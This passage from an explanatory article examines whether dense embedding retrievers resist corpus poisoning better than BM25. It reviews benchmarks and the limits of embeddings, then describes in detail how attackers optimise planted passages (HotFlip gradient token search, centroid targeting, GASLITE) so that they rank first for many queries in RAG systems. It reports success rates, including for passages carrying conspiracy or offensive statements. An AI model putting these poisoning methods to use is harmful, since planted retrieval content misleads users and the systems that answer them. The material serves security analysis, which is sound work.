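The training data contains no strange artificial text. NVIDIA trained its model on more than 50 million samples of ordinary language and computer code, from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, Stack Exchange and news sites, along with questions and answers written by language models. The model still produces a vector for any sequence of tokens, however senseless, but training has not corrected where the vectors for senseless sequences fall. Attackers who use optimised passages search among these sequences.

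### When the query and the passage meet

The dense retrievers described so far are bi-encoders. A bi-encoder processes the query and the passage separately and compares them only at the end, using a dot product or cosine similarity. The operator can therefore compute the passage embeddings in advance.

Compressing a whole passage into one vector loses detail. ColBERT, another model from 2020, keeps one vector for every token. At search time, it finds the passage token most similar to each query token and adds up these best similarities:

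*s*(*q*, *p*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ **q**ᵢ · **p**ⱼ

If the best match in the passage for "bank" scores 0.9 and the best match for "loan" scores 0.7, the passage scores their sum, 1.6. This design is called late interaction because the model processes the query and passage separately, and their tokens are compared only afterwards. Like BM25, it adds up a contribution from each query word, but a synonym can also count as a match. The index is much bigger, with perhaps a hundred vectors per passage instead of one, although later versions compress them. Schechter Vera and colleagues left such models out of their comparisons because of the difference in storage and speed.

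A cross-encoder takes the query and the passage as a single input and produces a score for the pair, as *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains. Self-attention can then relate the words of the query to the words of the passage in every layer, so the model can use details that a separate embedding would have blurred. But nothing can be computed in advance, so on the corpus of 2.7 million passages that Zou and colleagues attacked, a cross-encoder would have to run 2.7 million times for each query.

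Operators therefore use cross-encoders to rerank a short list from a faster retriever. *Claim2Source* reranked the top 100 candidates in a search for the scientific papers behind claims. Most of its rerankers scored one candidate at a time, but one, from Jina AI, considered several together. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) also reranked a top 100, and all three of the rerankers it introduced gave better rankings than the embedding model alone. A reranker can move a planted passage down the list, but it can't add a legitimate passage that the retriever missed.

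### Embedding models in 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3-Embedding in June 2025 in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). Its embeddings have 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 entries respectively, and each model accepts up to about 32,000 tokens. BERT's standard version had 110 million parameters and accepted up to 512 tokens. Perplexity and Jina AI both built embedding models from the Qwen3 language models. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) was also trained to imitate the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding.

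These models also introduced many users to task instructions. The best match for a query depends on the task, because someone who enters a question may want its answer or earlier versions of the same question. Qwen3-Embedding therefore puts a short description of the task in front of the query, which changes the query's embedding. Passages usually don't get a description, so the operator can change the task without recomputing the index.

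NVIDIA's model instead expects the word "query" before each query and "passage" before each passage. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which adapted retrieval models to modern Greek, followed this convention because average pooling includes the prefix's tokens. Perplexity's models need no prefix. The company argues that prefixes can hurt search when operators use them inconsistently in indexing and querying.

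Developers mostly compare models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the de facto reference leaderboard. Its overall scores cover many tasks besides search. The English version has 41 datasets in seven categories, including classification and clustering, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). The usual measure for retrieval is nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The table gives scores out of 100 on the retrieval part of the multilingual version.

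| Model | Released | nDCG@10 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | January 2024 | 59.3 | *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | July 2025 | 67.7 | The Decoder |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Embedding-4B | June 2025 | 69.6 | The Decoder |
| Perplexity pplx-embed-v1-4B | February 2026 | 69.7 | The Decoder |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-3-Embed-1B | July 2026 | 71.0 | NVIDIA |
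| NVIDIA Nemotron-3-Embed-8B | July 2026 | 75.5 | NVIDIA |

The gain since early 2024 is large. Model size does not explain all of it, because NVIDIA's one-billion-parameter model beat older models with four billion. But many of these figures come from the models' own developers, and settings such as the maximum text length can vary, so the gap of less than 0.1 between Perplexity's and Alibaba's models is not meaningful.

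Models also score higher on leaderboards when they have trained on the benchmark's own datasets. In April 2026, Microsoft's Harrier, with 27 billion parameters, led the overall multilingual ranking, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B was fourth. The table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* also shows that 78% of the benchmark was new to Harrier and 73% was new to the runner-up, compared with 99% for each of the next three models. Some of the top two models' advantage may therefore come from having trained on part of the benchmark.

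RTEB, a newer benchmark, tests only retrieval, in fields such as law, finance and health care, and keeps some of its datasets private. Nemotron-3-Embed-8B led its multilingual ranking in July 2026, with an average of 78.5 on the sixteen public datasets. Oldridge (2026) claims in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that NVIDIA's model family had the best RTEB results as of 30 November 2026. Cohere, a commercial rival, makes a similar claim based on other tests. Its September 2026 announcement, *Embed 5*, reports that its new Pro model had the highest average of any model it tested, but Cohere ran that comparison itself.

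A highly ranked embedding model may not do well on every kind of search. EmbeddingGemma 2 scored ten points higher than its predecessor on code but about one point lower on English text. Across 30 datasets, Li and colleagues found that models that take instructions performed best on average, while models specialised for multi-step reasoning often did worse on ordinary queries.

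## The argument that matching meaning is safer, and whether embeddings match meaning

On most public tests, current dense retrievers rank relevant passages higher than BM25 does, but nobody plants passages in those tests. The claim that dense retrievers are also harder to poison needs an argument of its own, and the most plausible one has five premises:

1. Keyword matching is easy to fool because it scores the words in a passage, not what the passage says.
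2. Embeddings score what the passage says.
3. In a dense retriever, therefore, only a passage that is really about the query can rank high.
4. A passage that is really about the query is unlikely to serve an attacker.
5. Better embedding models capture meaning more accurately, so premise 2 becomes truer over time and the protection grows.

Premise 1 has solid support. Under BM25, a planted passage that contains only the user's question can outscore a genuine answer, though someone who read both would not confuse them. If embeddings match meaning nearly as well as that reader, an attacker gains nothing by stuffing a passage with query words and has to write something that addresses the question. The argument only requires embeddings to follow meaning closely enough that simple tricks stop working.

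Parts of this argument are common in writing about retrieval, though mostly in discussions of accuracy. Li and colleagues say that dense retrieval can capture "semantic nuances". Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the field has moved from keyword matching towards embeddings that can represent "the full semantic meaning of language". They also dispute a common assumption, close to premise 5, that better training data and larger models will fix whatever embeddings still get wrong on realistic queries. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) write in *Fact or Facsimile?* that most RAG systems treat retrieved text as both relevant and reliable. They criticise this assumption, which is close to the conclusion the five premises support. None of the three papers combines these claims into an argument that dense retrieval resists poisoning.

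Ordinary text is enough to test premise 2, while premises 3, 4 and 5 need experiments with planted passages. If embeddings score a passage's meaning, texts with the same meaning should get similar embeddings even when they share few words, and texts with different meanings should get clearly different embeddings even when they share nearly all their words. Embeddings have become good at matching paraphrases, but they are much worse at separating texts that have different meanings and nearly the same words.

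### The same meaning in different words

Weller and colleagues measured the effect of vocabulary mismatch. They wrote 46 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and queries asking who likes a particular thing. In a second version, a language model replaced every item in the documents with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", while the queries stayed the same. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, which put it below most of the embedding models. Qwen3-Embedding's score fell by 38.9%, a clear advantage over BM25 but still a large loss for a system meant to match meaning. Some of the replacements were broader terms rather than exact synonyms, so part of the loss may reflect a real change in meaning.

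On ordinary search tasks, the advantage took longer to appear. In 2021, Nandan Thakur and colleagues released BEIR, a collection of retrieval tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking, to test models on kinds of data they had not trained on. The early BERT-based retrievers often did worse than BM25 on it. A model that had learned to match meaning in general should have performed better on new subjects, so BEIR was good evidence against premise 2 at the time.

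More recent results differ. Li and colleagues ran BM25 and eight dense retrievers on thirteen BEIR datasets and on BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document often takes some reasoning. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues point out in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) that relevant documents in BRIGHT often share few keywords with the query. The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100 for BM25 and two of the dense retrievers. Contriever is a BERT-type model released in 2022.

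| Test | BM25 | Contriever | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR, average of 13 datasets | 42.0 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia (Natural Questions) | 29.5 | 49.8 | 64.9 |
| Entity search (DBPedia) | 31.0 | 41.3 | 49.9 |
| Arguments on debatable topics (Touché-2020) | 44.4 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| BRIGHT, average of 12 datasets | 14.5 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| Finding the theorem that a problem needs (TheoremQA-T) | 4.9 | 4.0 | 39.3 |
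| Code retrieval (Pony) | 7.9 | 9.8 | 1.0 |

Qwen3-Embedding beat BM25 on twelve of the thirteen BEIR datasets, all except Touché-2020, where BM25 beat all eight dense retrievers. Some of the improvement since 2021 may come from training on data that resembles the benchmark, but that is unlikely to explain the theorem result. A mathematical problem and the theorem that solves it may have no distinctive words in common, so a model needs more than word overlap to score well on that task. But the same model did far worse than BM25 on Pony. An embedding model's ability to match meaning depends on its training data and can fail almost completely on unfamiliar material.

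Christopher Sciavolino and colleagues found a related weakness in 2021. Early dense retrievers often did worse than BM25 on simple questions about rare entities, such as little-known people, and were biased towards common ones. Dense retrievers seem to have improved since then, judging by the entity-search scores in the table, but those scores average over famous and obscure names. BM25 needs no training, whereas an embedding model can learn little about a name that rarely appears in its training data.

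### Small changes to the query

Li and colleagues also altered the queries in four datasets and measured how much ranking quality the eight dense retrievers lost. The losses in the table are for MS MARCO, a set of short web-search queries, and the examples come from Natural Questions.

| Change to the query | Example | Loss of ranking quality on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell one word | "party" becomes "paryt" | About 42% for Contriever, 6% to 12% for three general instruction-tuned models |
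| Replace one word with a synonym | "come out" becomes "arriving out" | 22% to 27% |
| Rephrase the whole query | "king from tekken" becomes "the King of Tekken" | 13% to 20% |
| Remove the common words | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible" | 3% to 10% |

Newer models cope much better with typing errors. The three general instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE, were all built on large language models. Size alone does not explain their advantage, because DIVER and ReasonEmbed, two reasoning-focused retrievers of similar size, lost about 27%. The gap between newer and older models was much narrower on synonyms. A retriever that scored only meaning would lose nothing when someone replaces a word with a true synonym, so a loss of about a quarter counts against premise 2.

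The figure needs some caution because a program made the substitutions, and some of them damaged the meaning. "Arriving out" is not English, and King is the name of a character in the Tekken games, not a title. In such cases the retriever was right to return different results. The effect also depends on query length. MS MARCO queries average six words, so changing one word alters a large part of the query. In HotpotQA, where queries average almost eighteen words, rephrasing reduced performance by only about 3%. Li and colleagues left BM25 out of this experiment, so the results don't show which family of retrievers loses more. But BM25 would probably lose a good deal too, since it cannot match synonyms.

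Swapping two random words in each Natural Questions query lowered Contriever's performance by only about 3%. One of the scrambled queries reads "who back the doc in plays to the future". A retriever that ranks passages almost the same way for this query as for the original is relying much more on the words than on the grammar. Performance fell further for several of the larger models, possibly because their embeddings depend more on word order.

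### Passages that mention the subject without answering the question

A reader who follows meaning can tell a passage that answers a question from one that only mentions its subject. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense retrievers can do the same. They used documents in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as where Albert Einstein studied. For each fact, they had a question and one evidence sentence that contained both the subject's name and the answer. They used these to build pairs of documents that differed in one respect, then compared the scores that six retrievers gave the two documents in each pair. Each test used 250 questions.

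In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer, so a retriever that looked for answers should have scored them about equally. It turned out that the retrievers favoured:

- the evidence sentence alone over the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- a document with the evidence at the beginning over one with the same evidence further down
- a document that used the same form of a name as the query over one with another form, such as "United States" instead of "US"
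- a document that repeated the subject's name over one that mentioned it less often

The researchers expressed these differences as *t*-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. In these tests, a value above 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. The preference for a document that matches a short name exactly over one that uses its longer form had a value of 14.4 for a fine-tuned version of Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the two most accurate models in the study. Values this high leave little doubt that the preference is real, but they measure how consistent it is, not how far it would move a document in the results.

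A fifth test replaced the evidence sentence in one document with a sentence about the same subject that did not contain the answer. Most of the retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, but this effect was often weaker than the effects of length, position or the form of a name. The original version of Contriever, which was trained without labelled questions and answers, scored the document without the answer higher.

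BM25 shares all of these tendencies except the preference for early evidence. Its formula rewards short passages, repeated query words and exact matches. The embeddings in this study therefore had many of the weaknesses that make keyword matching easy to exploit.

When the researchers combined several of these features, the retrievers almost always failed. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other had a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the six retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. Two other models, ColBERT and ReasonIR-8B (a retriever built on a large language model), did so in only 7.6% and 8.0% of cases, respectively.

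This test is harsher than most real searches. The embedding of a document mostly about a Nigerian town accurately reflects that subject. Operators normally split documents into chunks, which seldom contain one useful sentence amid text on an unrelated subject. The result shows that dense retrievers can rank a document highly for being about the right subject even when it doesn't contain the answer, but not that they miss the answer more than 90% of the time in practice.

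Fayyaz and colleagues then added a false sentence to the first type of document, for example that Electronic Arts had published the game. Five of the six retrievers scored this document above the one with the true answer in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of them. When given the true document, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. When it was given the false one, the study reports a 34% drop in performance compared with giving it no document. The researchers gave the documents to the language model directly, so the 34% measures the harm a false document does once it has been retrieved, not how often a full RAG system would retrieve one.

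### One changed fact

Wu and colleagues went further and changed only the facts. They used FACTOR, a benchmark in which each item has an opening statement and four continuations. One continuation is true, and the other three are copies of it, each with a single error. In one example, the opening describes the name "Telegraph Act". The true continuation says such a bill may have been known as a "Telegraph Bill", while a false one says "Wireless Bill".

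The study compared twelve retrievers and rerankers with the language models they were built from. The original models chose the continuation to which they assigned the highest probability after the opening, and typically got 60% to 70% right. The retrievers chose the continuation whose embedding was closest to the opening's, and typically got 25% to 35% right. Guessing would get 25%. Across all the pairs, accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, with a median of 28.

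Wu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training makes the models lose factual knowledge. It may, but the 28-point drop does not measure how much, because the two kinds of model were tested differently. The original language model processes the opening and the continuation together, and was trained only to predict how texts continue. The retriever embeds them separately, and has mostly learned to match questions with passages. Its score would probably be lower even if it had kept all its knowledge. The retrievers' own scores are more informative. When four texts differ in one fact, the true one has the closest embedding only slightly more often than chance.

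A second experiment shows that the embeddings are better at finding texts on the right subject than at picking the factually correct continuation from four candidates. The researchers tested SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the highest-scoring retriever, with 996 continuations from other items added to the original four. Its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. Wu and colleagues treat this as a significant deterioration, but a random choice among 1,000 candidates would be right 0.1% of the time. For four out of five of the items that the retriever had answered correctly, none of the added texts came closer to the opening than the true continuation did.

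The study's other evidence is weaker. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the true continuations so that they kept their meaning but resembled the opening as little as possible. On the items that one retriever and one reranker had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell to about 30%. This fits the view that the scores depend on wording. But the false continuations kept their original wording, which gave them an advantage. Also, a model that scores close to chance gets many of its answers right by luck, so almost any change to the texts would have made it get some of those wrong.

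Premise 2 is that embeddings capture a passage's meaning, and a false passage has a meaning too. Read narrowly, the premise does not require embeddings to separate true statements from false ones, so low scores on FACTOR do not refute it. The low scores do rule out a broader reading, more useful to a safety argument, on which capturing the meaning of a false passage includes detecting that it is false.

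### Negation

Negation tests the narrow reading, because it can reverse a claim while leaving its subject and nearly all its words unchanged. NevIR, a 2023 benchmark, consists of pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a retriever gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking would succeed on 25% of pairs. A retriever that ignored the negation would rank the same document first for both queries and score zero.

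In the original study, most models did no better than random ranking. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), by van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, repeated the study and added newer models, including embedding models from OpenAI and Alibaba. It found some progress, for example in GritLM, an embedding model built on a Mistral language model. Large language models that reorder a whole list of results did best, but still worse than people.

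The researchers used a second benchmark in which each query excludes something, such as a query for flowers, other than tulips, that grow in the Netherlands. Only cross-encoders and the language models that reorder lists, which process the query and the document together, did reasonably well on both benchmarks. Further training on one benchmark did not reliably help with the other, which suggests that the models had learned patterns specific to a dataset more than negation in general. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) also reports that dense models underperform on queries that contain negation.

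Scores on NevIR do not seem to correlate with ordinary measures of ranking quality. One likely reason is that few collections contain two documents that differ only by a "not", so a retriever can ignore negation and still do well on a leaderboard. An attacker could create such a pair by copying a legitimate passage and reversing its claim.

### What a single vector can represent

Weller and colleagues argue that even better-trained models would have some of these failures, because the method requires each query and each passage to fit into one vector of fixed length.

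Suppose a corpus has *n* passages and users may want any set of *k* of them. For each set, there has to be a query vector that scores those *k* passages above all the others by a clear gap, which the proof calls 2γ. Two query vectors that return different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit into a space with *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of entries in each embedding. Since there are C(*n*, *k*) possible sets, with C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* passages from *n*, this gives

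C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^*d*

If γ is 0.1 and the corpus holds a million passages, the embeddings need at least 52 entries to make every set of 10 passages retrievable, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Embeddings from current models have up to about 4,096 entries. Ordinary RAG needs far fewer. For the corpus of 2.7 million passages in the main PoisonedRAG experiments, with five passages per question, the formula gives a minimum of 29.

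Real embedding models need vectors with many more entries than this minimum. Weller and colleagues showed this with LIMIT, a larger version of the test with people and the things they like. It has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, each with exactly two right documents. The embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. On the version with 46 documents, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two. The researchers also adjusted vectors directly until they gave the right results, and found that 12 entries were enough for this smaller version.

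If 12 entries are enough and models with thousands still fail, the length of the vector cannot be the main cause. Wikum and colleagues (October 2026) looked for another cause by keeping the stored document embeddings fixed and calculating, for each query, the vector that would retrieve as many of the right documents as possible. On nearly all of the twenty datasets they tested, these ideal query vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. The query vectors that the models produced rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%.

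The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because when only one document is right and all vectors have length 1, a query vector that copies that document's vector always succeeds. A more telling result is that Qwen3-Embedding-4B, after further training, learned the LIMIT training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries of exactly the same kind. A model that keeps one vector per token, like ColBERT, found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues suggest that the token vectors help because they let the model match words in the query directly with words in the document. They also caution that other training methods might narrow the gap.

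Vector length may still matter for other tasks. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while embeddings with several vectors could remain a manageable size. In their tests, further training improved multi-vector models substantially but single-vector models only marginally. They designed the task to separate the two approaches, so their results give little indication of how often ordinary searches run into this limit.

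A single vector is a poor record of the particular things a passage says, whether the cause is geometry or learning. In LIMIT, a document might state that someone likes Hawaiian pizza, sports cars and several dozen other things. The document's embedding reflects that it lists someone's tastes, but doesn't reliably reflect whether a particular item is on the list. BM25 finds the item as long as the query uses the same word for it.

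### Topic and phrasing, but not truth or source

Embeddings also don't record where a passage comes from. The same sentence gets the same embedding whether a medical journal or an anonymous forum user published it. An operator could add the publisher's name to each passage before computing the embedding, but an attacker could type a respected name into the planted text. BM25 has the same limitation. To account for a source's reliability, a dense retriever would need evidence from outside the passage, as web search engines did.

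Premise 2 is therefore true only in a weaker form. Embeddings reflect a passage's topic, often even when the vocabulary changes completely, but they also reflect its phrasing, including features such as length and repetition that have little to do with meaning. They reflect individual claims and negations unreliably, and they don't reflect whether a passage is true or where it came from. This weaker premise still offers some support for premise 3, because a passage on the wrong topic might well rank low. It offers very little for premise 4, because a false passage can be as close to a question's topic as a true one.

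## Passages optimised to sit close to many queries

An off-topic passage ranks low if nobody has optimised it to rank high. As a control, Ben-Tov and Sharif took their corpus of 8.8 million web passages and added offensive statements unrelated to the test queries. None of their nine dense retrievers ranked any of these statements in the top ten. Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that only a passage about the query can rank high. A dense retriever ranks passages by their embeddings alone, so the premise fails if a text unrelated to a query can have an embedding close to the query's.

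BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens can form about 10²²⁴ different sequences of 50 tokens, and the model assigns a vector even to the meaningless ones. An attacker needs only one sequence whose vector is close to those of many queries. Trying sequences at random would take far too long, but an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes of wording bring the vector closer.

### How gradients guide the choice of words

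The standard method is HotFlip, which Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 as a way to fool text classifiers. Zhong and colleagues adapted it to retrieval. The attacker takes a sample of *n* queries, computes their embeddings **q**₁ to **q**ₙ, and looks for a passage whose embedding **a** has the highest possible average dot product with them:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ **q**ᵢ · **a** = **c** · **a**, where **c** = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **q**ᵢ

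The vector **c** is the average, or centroid, of the query embeddings. The equation means the attacker has a single target, however many queries the sample contains.

The attacker can't choose **a** directly, only the words that produce it. Each token enters the network as a fixed starting vector **x**. The gradient **g** at that position lists how fast the score would rise as each entry of **x** increased. Exchanging the token for another one, with starting vector **x**′, therefore changes the score by roughly

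(**x**′ − **x**) · **g**

Suppose **x** is (0.2, 0.1) and **g** is (0.5, −0.3). Switching to a token at (0.6, 0) should raise the score by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23, while switching to one at (0.1, 0.9) should lower it by 0.29. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model once for each token.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. Zhong and colleagues therefore took the 100 tokens ranked highest by the estimate, ran the passage through the model with each of them, and kept the one with the highest actual score. They started from a random passage in the corpus and repeated this step 5,000 times, choosing a random position each time.

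To make several passages, the researchers grouped the sample queries with similar embeddings and optimised one passage for each group. The passages do not read like language. The one for a group of basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell", the names of a team and a player, among dozens of unrelated words.

### Why related queries are easier to capture

Suppose embeddings have two entries and length 1, and three queries lie at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average has the same direction as (0.86, 0.50). A planted passage at that point has cosines of 0.86, 0.99 and 0.92 with the three queries. If the closest genuine passage to each query has a cosine of 0.85, the planted passage ranks first for all three.

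Now suppose the queries lie at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their average points towards (0, 1), and a passage there has cosines of 0, 1 and 0, so it outranks the genuine answer only for the second query. Moving it would not help, because any point close enough to one query to outrank that query's genuine answer is too far from the other two. The attacker would need to plant three passages, one for each query.

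When all vectors have length 1, the length of the average query vector equals the highest average cosine that a single passage can reach. It is 0.93 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. If an attacker targets questions about one person or product, the queries resemble the first group, but the full range of questions users might ask is more like the second. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and an attacker may not find a text for every point in the space, so only experiments can show how far this example applies to real systems.

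### The same attack on dense retrievers and on BM25

Zhong and colleagues optimised passages on the training queries of Natural Questions, inserted them into its 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 3,452 new queries. Most of the planted passages had 50 tokens, but those for ColBERT had 250. The table gives the percentage of the new queries that returned a planted passage in the top twenty. ANCE is another early dense retriever that learned from labelled questions.

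| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted passages | 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| ColBERT | 0.1 | 8.5 | 20.1 |
| BM25 | Not reported | Not reported | 0 |

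Dense retrievers differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to this attack. A single passage captured most queries on the original Contriever but none on either version of DPR. But with 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack reached at least half of the queries on each of the five single-vector retrievers.

ColBERT keeps one vector per token, so the attacker has no single vector to move, and exchanging one token changes only a small part of the score. Longer passages helped the attacker because they offer more tokens for the query's tokens to match. The attack reached 20.1% of queries, but only 11.5% when passages were limited to 50 tokens. On the fine-tuned version of Contriever, passages longer than 20 tokens were no more effective.

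Planted passages were also retrieved for queries on subjects they were not made for. When Zhong and colleagues inserted the 50 passages for Contriever into other collections, at least one reached the top twenty results for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. When they repeated the test using only the passage made for the cluster of training queries most similar to each query, success on the scientific papers fell to 28.6%. The other successes must have come from passages made for less similar queries, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

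These passages are meaningless to a reader, but an attacker can add a readable message by fixing part of the text and optimising the rest. When the researchers began every passage with a sentence from a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails, one passage was retrieved for 11.7% of queries on Contriever, and ten were enough to reach 59.6%. Unrestricted passages were retrieved much more often, but users would still see the message within two or three searches.

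The study's only keyword-matching result, for BM25, goes against the claim that matching meaning is safer. The corpus, queries and number of planted passages were the same as for the dense retrievers. When the researchers optimised passages for BM25's own score, the best text for a group of queries was a single word repeated, such as "what" 50 times. No query returned such a passage. The 50 passages made for Contriever did no better when BM25 ranked them.

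BM25's formula explains both failures. Each word in the vocabulary contributes separately to the score, as if it had its own dimension. Two questions on different subjects usually share only common words, so their directions are nearly at right angles, as in the second group of the worked example. No single word would match both "earthquake" and "guitar". Shared words like "what" have low weights, and repetition can multiply a word's weight by at most 2.2, so a genuine passage with one rare word from the question easily scores higher. An embedding model instead compresses all subjects into the same few hundred dimensions, and some texts have vectors that lie between many subjects.

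The 0% result shows only that keyword matching resists passages meant for thousands of different queries. Dividing the 132,803 training queries into 50 groups left more than 2,600 queries for each passage, and the attack maximised the average score over the whole group. A rare word that would win one query hardly changes that average. An attacker who wrote for a handful of questions would surely have reached some of them, and one who knows the exact question can beat BM25 by copying it into the passage.

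### A stronger attack on nine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif presented their attack, GASLITE, at a computer security conference in 2025. It builds on HotFlip but makes several replacements for each gradient calculation, and it averages the gradient over slightly altered versions of the passage, which makes the estimates more accurate. During the search, it also discards token sequences that would turn into different tokens when written out as text and read back in, because an attacker can only insert text into a corpus. Zhong's group had made the unrealistic assumption that the attacker controls the tokens, so their success rates may be too high for an attacker who can only submit text.

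Each planted passage was a fixed statement followed by about 100 optimised tokens. For each of 50 known queries, one such passage ranked first on all nine retrievers. One query asked for the name of the horse of Hopalong Cassidy, a fictional cowboy. On E5, a popular open retriever, the best genuine passage named the horse, Topper, and had a cosine similarity of 0.905 with the query. The planted passage had a similarity of 0.976, although it opened with an insult to disabled people and continued with a jumble of words. Several of those words came from the question, but the passage did not name the horse, and no reader would say it was about a horse.

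A much simpler method also worked fairly well on known queries. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added the query after the fixed statement, the passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever, and first place for 6% to 84%. This method beat Zhong's original attack on three of the nine retrievers, mainly because many of that attack's tokens were not preserved when converted to text.

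The attacker's knowledge of the queries made a large difference. For the middle level, the researchers chose eight topics, including Harry Potter, mortgages, vaccines and golf, gave the attacker half of the queries on each, and tested the passages on the other half. For the broadest level, they gave the attacker 25,000 general queries and tested the passages on about 7,000 new ones. The table shows the percentage of queries with a planted passage in the top ten.

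| Retriever | Similarity measure | Known query, copied into 1 passage | Topic, 10 optimised passages | Any subject, 100 optimised passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 96 | 100 | 93.6 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | Dot product | 59 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
| Arctic | Cosine | 90 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | Cosine | 59 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 31 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 45 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
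| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 57 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 33 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 33 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Ten passages are about a millionth of the corpus, yet on all nine retrievers they reached the top hundred for nearly every unseen query on a topic. Averaged over the retrievers, copying sample queries reached only about 1% of topic queries, compared with 16% for Zhong's attack and 61% for GASLITE. The passages also worked on test queries that were less like the sample. On the 30% least similar to any sample query, success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, the two topics checked.

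Broad queries were much harder to capture, as the worked example suggests. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the typical result as 5% to 20%, but only four of the nine retrievers fall in that range. Three are below it, and the two versions of Contriever are far above it. Ben-Tov and Sharif regard Contriever as unusually vulnerable and warn that earlier studies relied on it too much. It was also the least accurate of the nine on these queries before any attack. But accuracy does not explain the rest of the ranking, since E5 and Arctic were the two most accurate retrievers and also the easiest cosine-based models to attack.

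A low success rate could mean that the retriever resists attack or that the search for words was not good enough. To find out which, the researchers placed vectors exactly at the averages of the query clusters, without searching for words to produce them. For broad queries, this raised success from 18.6% to 81.1% on Arctic and from 9.5% to 47.1% on E5, but only from 0.9% to 1.3% on MiniLM. Better search algorithms could therefore make Arctic and E5 much easier to attack. On MiniLM, the obstacle is how the embeddings are arranged, so an attacker would need more passages or a better way of grouping the queries.

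### Competing passages and a working chat system

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two obstacles in real systems that an experiment with nine retrievers and one corpus may still miss: well-covered subjects and software that splits up documents.

In the first test, they invented a mobile phone brand and tried to promote it to people looking for a new phone. The corpus already mentioned the iPhone and related words in about 115,000 passages, and they added 200 more that promoted competing brands, some of which answered the test queries directly. On E5, ten copies of a plain advertisement for the invented brand never reached the top ten. Ten optimised versions reached the top ten for 76% of the unseen queries, compared with 75% for the iPhone.

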